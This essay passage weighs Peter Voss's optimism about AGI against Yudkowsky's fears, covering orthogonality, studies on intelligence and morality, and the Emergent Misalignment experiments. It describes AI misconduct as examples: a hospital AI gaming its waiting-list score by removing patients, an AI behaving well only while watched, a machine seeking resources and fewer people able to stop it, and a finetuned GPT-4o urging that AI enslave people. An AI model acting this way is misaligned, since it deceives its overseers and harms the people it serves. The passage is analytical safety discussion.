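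The argument works best for a machine that pursues one goal without limit. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 post, a reader who had bet him that AI would not destroy the world objected that machines raised in a human world would not have utility functions at all. Voss never described his AGI as this kind of maximiser either. Omohundro also thought AIs would protect themselves partly by forming alliances for mutual defence, which would give them a reason to treat people well as long as people's help was useful.

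### The moral realist's answer

The best reply to the orthogonality thesis comes from philosophers who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, and that a fully rational agent responds to them. According to a summary of David Chalmers's *The Singularity*, most plans for controlling a machine's values assume, as David Hume did, that values are independent of intelligence. If Hume was wrong and Immanuel Kant was right, a more rational machine will have better values.

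An example from Derek Parfit supports the idea that a goal can be irrational in itself. He imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, and on Tuesday he will suffer as much as anyone, but most people still think his preference is irrational. If they are right, wanting to turn the world into paperclips may be irrational too, and we might expect a machine that reasons brilliantly about everything else to notice that.

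This reply is also worth taking seriously for an engineering reason. Nobody knows how to write down a complete description of what people value, so an advanced AI would probably have to learn much of its goal. That could involve reasoning about what is worth pursuing, which might lead the AI to question its original goal. A machine that studied moral philosophy in order to deceive people would also encounter the arguments against what it was doing.

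But Parfit's man can plan, calculate and predict as well as anyone else. If we call him irrational, we are using a sense of "rational" that includes caring about the right things, and a machine's skill at science or engineering would not show that it was rational in that sense. A consistent but mistaken morality might never be exposed in the way that experiments can expose a false theory in physics. More thinking might therefore make a machine's values more coherent without making them better.

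Still, the reply is strong enough that nobody should treat the orthogonality thesis as obvious. In 2016 Yudkowsky himself listed being wrong about moral internalism as one possible explanation for a good outcome. But the reply is awkward for Voss to borrow, because Kant thought reason could impose duties on us regardless of our interests, and Voss and Rand both wanted an ethics without such duties.

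### Evidence from people

Psychologists have studied whether more intelligent people are more moral, and the results differ partly because they measured different things.

In *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, Dolan (2025) describes two studies by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates. They gave British adults a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. In the first study, 802 people answered the questionnaire, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 new participants completed the questionnaire and tests in one session, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. In both studies, people with higher reasoning scores endorsed all six values less strongly, though the associations were modest.

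Voss could dismiss the results for authority and purity, which an Objectivist would not count as virtues, but the result for care is harder to dismiss. However, the questionnaire recorded what people said about their values, not how they behaved. The pattern is also the same for all six values, so it might arise partly because people who reason better are more reluctant to agree strongly with general statements.

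Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argues the opposite in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* He starts from the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade since the early twentieth century. At that rate, a person of average intelligence today would have scored 130 a century ago. Most of the gain was in abstract reasoning. Shermer thinks this helped people put themselves in a stranger's position and partly explains why violence has fallen and rights have spread.

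These trends are weak evidence because wealth, schooling and many other things changed over the same century. IQ scores were also rising during some of the worst violence in history. Bailey, who agrees that violence per person has declined, puts the number of violent deaths in the twentieth century at 262 million and blames governments for most of them.

Shermer's evidence about individuals is better. Many studies since the 1980s have found less violent crime among more intelligent and educated people, even after controlling for class, age, sex and race. These findings concern conduct, but clever criminals may be harder to catch, which would exaggerate the effect in studies that counted arrests or convictions. Ian Deary and colleagues found in 2008 that British children with higher IQs at age 10 were more anti-racist and socially liberal at 30. That finding, like Zakharin and Bates's, concerns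 attitudes. The two are compatible, because intelligence could make people both less attached to traditional values and less prejudiced.

Intelligence probably makes people somewhat less violent. But in Shermer's account, evolution made people kind to their relatives and suspicious of outsiders, and reasoning then extended that kindness to more people. An AI that started with no kindness would have nothing to extend, so Yudkowsky could be right about machines even if Shermer is entirely right about people.

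### Yudkowsky's position today

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic now than when he spoke of a coin flip. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fairly summarizes his view. He defended it in January 2026 in an online debate with Sandberg and two other veterans of the Extropians list, Max More and Natasha Vita-More. Voss introduced the recording.

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the optimists, reports that Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. In 2001 he had hoped that designers would deliberately build a machine's goals. Developers now train large language models instead, and he argues that nobody can inspect these models well enough to know why they do what they do. He is convinced that a superintelligence made this way would inevitably cause human extinction.

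More replied that everyone alive is already dying of ageing and that AGI could help. Other participants said that language models might only be tools for building the next kind of AI, which could be transparent and reason like a scientist. Voss, who thinks language models lead away from AGI, has long wanted to build a different kind of AI. A transparent machine would address Yudkowsky's complaint about black boxes, but its goals could still be bad, and its makers would have to recognise this and be able to correct them.

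The optimists also wanted several layers of imperfect safeguards, so that one layer would catch what another missed. If three safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together only once in a thousand cases. In 2016, Yudkowsky had given a reason to distrust such calculations when he compared AI safety to cryptography. If something goes wrong, a powerful intelligence may be searching the safeguards for flaws and looking for a plan that gets past all of them at once.

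Yudkowsky proposes a global treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. If the essential knowledge is as widespread as Voss thought, such a treaty could work only if building a superintelligence also requires data centres too big to hide.

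## Whether an AGI would have harmful aims, and whether safety research is needed

Voss does not share Yudkowsky's fear of extinction. He told InTechnology that he was "not really that concerned about risk from AI directly". He worried more about sudden wealth, because he expected AGI to make goods and services so cheap that everyone would in effect win the lottery, and many lottery winners cope badly. On The Virtual CISO Podcast (2023), he recalled advising a famous director on a film script about AI and asking why the machines couldn't help people at the end.

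Voss gives four main reasons for his confidence that an AGI would be benign. He argues that it would have no agenda of its own, that a catastrophe would require a very intelligent machine to do something very stupid, that companies want to sell useful products, and that people who misuse AI are the greater danger. If he is right on all four points, little safety research is needed.

### An AGI with no agenda

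Voss told an audience in Florida in 2005 that an AGI would have a mind of its own in an important sense, but would have no agenda for its life unless its makers designed one. He saw little reason for them to do so, since people want machines to do things for people. In 2023 he gave the example of developers who train one AI to the level of a cancer researcher with a doctorate and then make a million copies. The copies would do cancer research because their makers built them for it, and Voss asked what would drive them to take over the world.

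An AGI's research could itself give it a motive to harm people. Omohundro argued that most goals give a machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and his argument applies to curing cancer too. An AGI trying to get results sooner would benefit from more computers and laboratories, and from having fewer people who can stop an experiment. Neither this argument nor Yudkowsky's example of a machine that makes paperclips depends on the AI resenting people, unlike the films Voss made fun of, in which an AI takes revenge for the way people treated Windows.

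Voss also wants to build a machine that acts on its own initiative. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), he and Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade complained that AI researchers had neglected agency. They described intelligent entities as agents that start actions themselves and adapt to changing goals. Voss could reply that these goals would all serve the task the owner had set, like an employee's plans for the week. But the owner of a million AGIs working as fast researchers would never see most of their plans. In 2002 Voss had also allowed that a system might form its own goals, which need not serve the owner's task.

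### Aims that nobody chose

Voss's claim also assumes that a machine has only the aims its designers intend. This is plausible for a program with handwritten rules. But developers of a language model adjust billions of numbers until the model's output scores well on training examples, and the model may learn more from those examples than they intended.

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a model on one narrow harmful task can make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some of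 these recommended that AI enslave people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none to the same questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

They also trained a copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy almost never gave misaligned answers, so the code alone did not cause the change. The important difference seems to be that in the first set of examples the assistant was harming a user who trusted it.

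Nobody had designed this model to be hostile to people, so a machine can acquire bad aims without anyone intending it. But the researchers did choose bad examples, and Voss could fairly say that no sensible company would train a product on sabotage. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has similar effects.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why the bad conduct is broad but affects some questions much more than others. They found that models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned the later answers would be. The bad examples may therefore partly bring out tendencies that the model already has. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

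This gives some support to Voss's complaint to Agiledrop that developers train language models on uncurated material from across the internet. He would use a carefully designed curriculum instead. That would plausibly help, but developers would still have to find out what the machine had learned from it.

### A failure of intelligence

The technology site Next Big Future reports that Voss called catastrophic misalignment a "bogus" problem because it would be a massive failure of intelligence. He often argues this way about everyday products. When Amazon's Alexa listened in on a private conversation, he said the problem was that it wasn't smart enough to know the conversation was irrelevant. He doesn't think his Tesla can drive itself, because too many situations on the road require reasoning. On this view, a machine is dangerous when it acts on its own but can't think about what it is doing.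 Voss expects such machines to get stuck or crash before they do much damage.

He is right about these cases, in which the machine misunderstands its surroundings or its user. But a machine can also do harm when it understands both. Suppose a hospital trains an AI to shorten its waiting list, and scores it by the number of names left on the list. The AI discovers that it can remove patients who miss a phone call. It knows that the hospital wanted to treat these people, but it has still achieved its aim, because the hospital mistakenly left this wish out of the score. A more intelligent AI would understand the hospital better and also find more ways to shorten the list.

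People on Yudkowsky's side of the dispute compare such a machine to a genie that understands a wish but doesn't care what the wisher really wanted. Programmers cannot solve this by telling the AI to work out what they meant and do it, unless they have already built one that cares what they meant. Similarly, we know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but we use contraception anyway.

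A defender of Voss can answer that nobody would build an AGI by giving it one order and leaving it unsupervised. Its teachers would reward it throughout its development for showing them its plans and asking about vague instructions. By the time it was powerful, asking would be a habit, and the hospital's AI would check before it removed anyone. This is a good reply, and it is stronger now that language models usually interpret even careless instructions as the user intended.

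But such an upbringing could teach an AI either to find out what people want or to avoid their disapproval. Both lessons lead it to ask questions while people can see what it is doing. An AI that learned only to avoid disapproval has no reason to ask once it can hide its actions, and being more intelligent would not give it a motive to find out what people want. Its developers need a way to tell which lesson it learned, and finding one is a large part of alignment research.

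### What customers pay for

Voss's other reason for calling the problem bogus, according to Next Big Future, is that developers build in commercially useful motives. On The Virtual CISO Podcast he said that the AIs people will want to build and be able to sell are assistants. Some of his business experience supports this. He told Agiledrop that many large companies refuse to use language models for anything critical unless a person checks the output, because their legal and marketing departments won't approve it.

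Voss thinks existing law can deal with sellers who overpromise. If a company claims that its model gives reliable medical advice, he said, somebody should sue it for false advertising. He also thought that a lawyer who had cited cases invented by ChatGPT was responsible for the tools he used.

A company that wants to sell an honest assistant does not necessarily know how to make one. Most customers presumably prefer honesty, but a customer who sees only the finished task may not notice that the assistant cheated. The company therefore needs tests that catch cheating before the product goes on sale, and a way to correct it. Commercial pressure gives the company a reason to do this research, but the research is still necessary.

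Voss himself has described how little the market demands, calling it "pretty wild" that companies worth billions sell a product and openly say they have no idea how it works.

### Misuse and the law

In 2005 Voss said that the power of AGI in the wrong human hands was a much bigger concern than an evil AGI. He did not expect the law to help. He thought governments might try to keep AGI for themselves and ban ordinary people from having it, but that they would run out of time and that a ban would be impractical anyway. For scams and misinformation, he has proposed that online services check who their users are, so that victims could rely on the ordinary law of libel and false advertising. He admitted that such checks would be bad for whistleblowers.

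Yudkowsky can agree that misuse is dangerous. Misuse is also a reason for safety research, because a developer who doesn't want an AI to help a terrorist has to make it recognise a disguised request and keep refusing when the terrorist tries again. To do this, the developer has to give the machine a lasting aim that its user doesn't share.

Voss's plans for distributing AGI would make misuse harder to prevent. He told InTechnology that the systems his company was building could run on a five-year-old laptop. He expects a personal AGI to run eventually on something like a smartphone, and thinks anybody should have access to the core technology. He estimates that training a large language model costs $100 million or more. Governments can find the few companies able to spend that much, but not everyone with a laptop. If Voss is right about how to build AGI, he is probably also right that the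 law could not contain it. Terrorists could then get a tireless expert assistant as easily as cancer researchers could.

### The Friendly AI guidelines and the "AI risk industry"

Yudkowsky's institute once had a similarly low opinion of the law. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted its prediction that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He thought this was a fundamental error and that safe AI depended on politics.

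The institute wanted developers to make the machine itself safe. Its guidelines recommended particular design features, and Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* as background to them. In a reply to Hibbard, Schoon explained the idea behind the guidelines, which was that an AI should understand why its values are good so that it can work them out again as its mind and the world change. Schoon argued that values would be easier to corrupt if a programmer simply fixed them permanently. Hibbard preferred to start the AI with simple measures of human happiness and ensure it reasoned accurately. Schoon worried that an AI that followed such values literally might fill people with tiny machines that kept them blissful.

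Voss's essay on the guidelines appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's list of his writings, with "Friendly" in quotation marks in its title. His views elsewhere resemble Yudkowsky's in that he wants an AI that can work out moral principles for itself. He also takes human flourishing as given and relies on accurate reasoning for the rest, which is close to Hibbard's proposal. Schoon's worry therefore applies to Voss's view too. Flourishing is a better goal than happiness but harder to define, and an AI could pursue a distorted version of it with flawless logic. Under the guidelines, developers would deal with this kind of problem before building a powerful AI.

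Voss now complains about what he calls the "AI risk industry". On The Virtual CISO Podcast he said that it had received hundreds of millions of dollars and that thousands of people made a living from it, while nobody got paid to debunk its claims. He cited Nick Bostrom, whom he called very smart, as someone who earned his living by telling people how dangerous AI is. Voss has a point, because people whose job is to study a danger have a reason to keep finding it, and weak arguments can survive in a field with few critics. But he also told Agiledrop that tens or hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI development. The people who receive that money, including Voss, have a reason to play the danger down, and their motives are no better a guide to the size of the risk than Bostrom's.

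### Voss's own machine

Voss can discount the experiments with GPT-4o because it is a language model. He and Jovanović thought it "extremely unlikely" that minor enhancements would turn such models into AGI. Their reasons included the models' poor reliability and predictability, toxic output, weak reasoning and inability to keep learning after training. In June 2025, Voss was still arguing that language models might be the wrong path to AGI, in MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss*.

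The complaint about reasoning is out of date, since the models of 2026 reason far better than those of 2023. But Voss is right that a fault in one kind of machine need not appear in another. His objection would still offer little reassurance if developers of language models reached AGI first. His objection also relies on safety research, since he and Jovanović cited work by Andy Zou and colleagues on attacks that defeat the safety training of aligned models to show that language models are unreliable.

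Voss's alternative is cognitive AI, which starts from an account of what human thinking requires. *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) describes how Aigo stores what it learns in a graph of connected concepts, which it updates as it goes along. Voss says the commercial version is completely "scrutable", meaning its developers know exactly why it gives an answer and what to change if they want a different one. This would be an advantage for safety, because it would be much harder for such a system to have an aim its developers didn't know about.

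The advantage might not last. The commercial system still contains hand-written rules and functions. Voss and Jovanović planned to replace these with concept structures that the system could adapt, and to let it acquire knowledge increasingly on its own. They also planned to take much of its common-sense knowledge from language models, after checking it. A programmer can read through a few thousand concepts, but might not be able to follow a system that had formed millions and kept revising them.

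The company tested Aigo in August 2023. Aigo started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person" and "red". The testers gave it 419 simple statements, some of which corrected earlier ones. For example, they told it that Tina wanted a dog and a cat, and then that she wanted only a cat. They asked 737 questions, and Aigo answered 88.89% correctly. On the same test, Claude 2 scored 35.33% and GPT-4 scored less than 1%. The company ran the test itself, although Voss and Jovanović wrote that an outside party should ideally develop such benchmarks.

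The test measured learning and recall. Aigo had no opportunity to gain anything by cheating, deceiving someone or exceeding its instructions, so the result is not evidence about the aims of a cognitive AGI. Voss could test his view by setting tasks for successive versions of Aigo in which they could score higher by breaking a rule their owner cared about. If greater intelligence makes a machine behave better, the later versions should break the rule less often, even if nobody has trained them to follow it.
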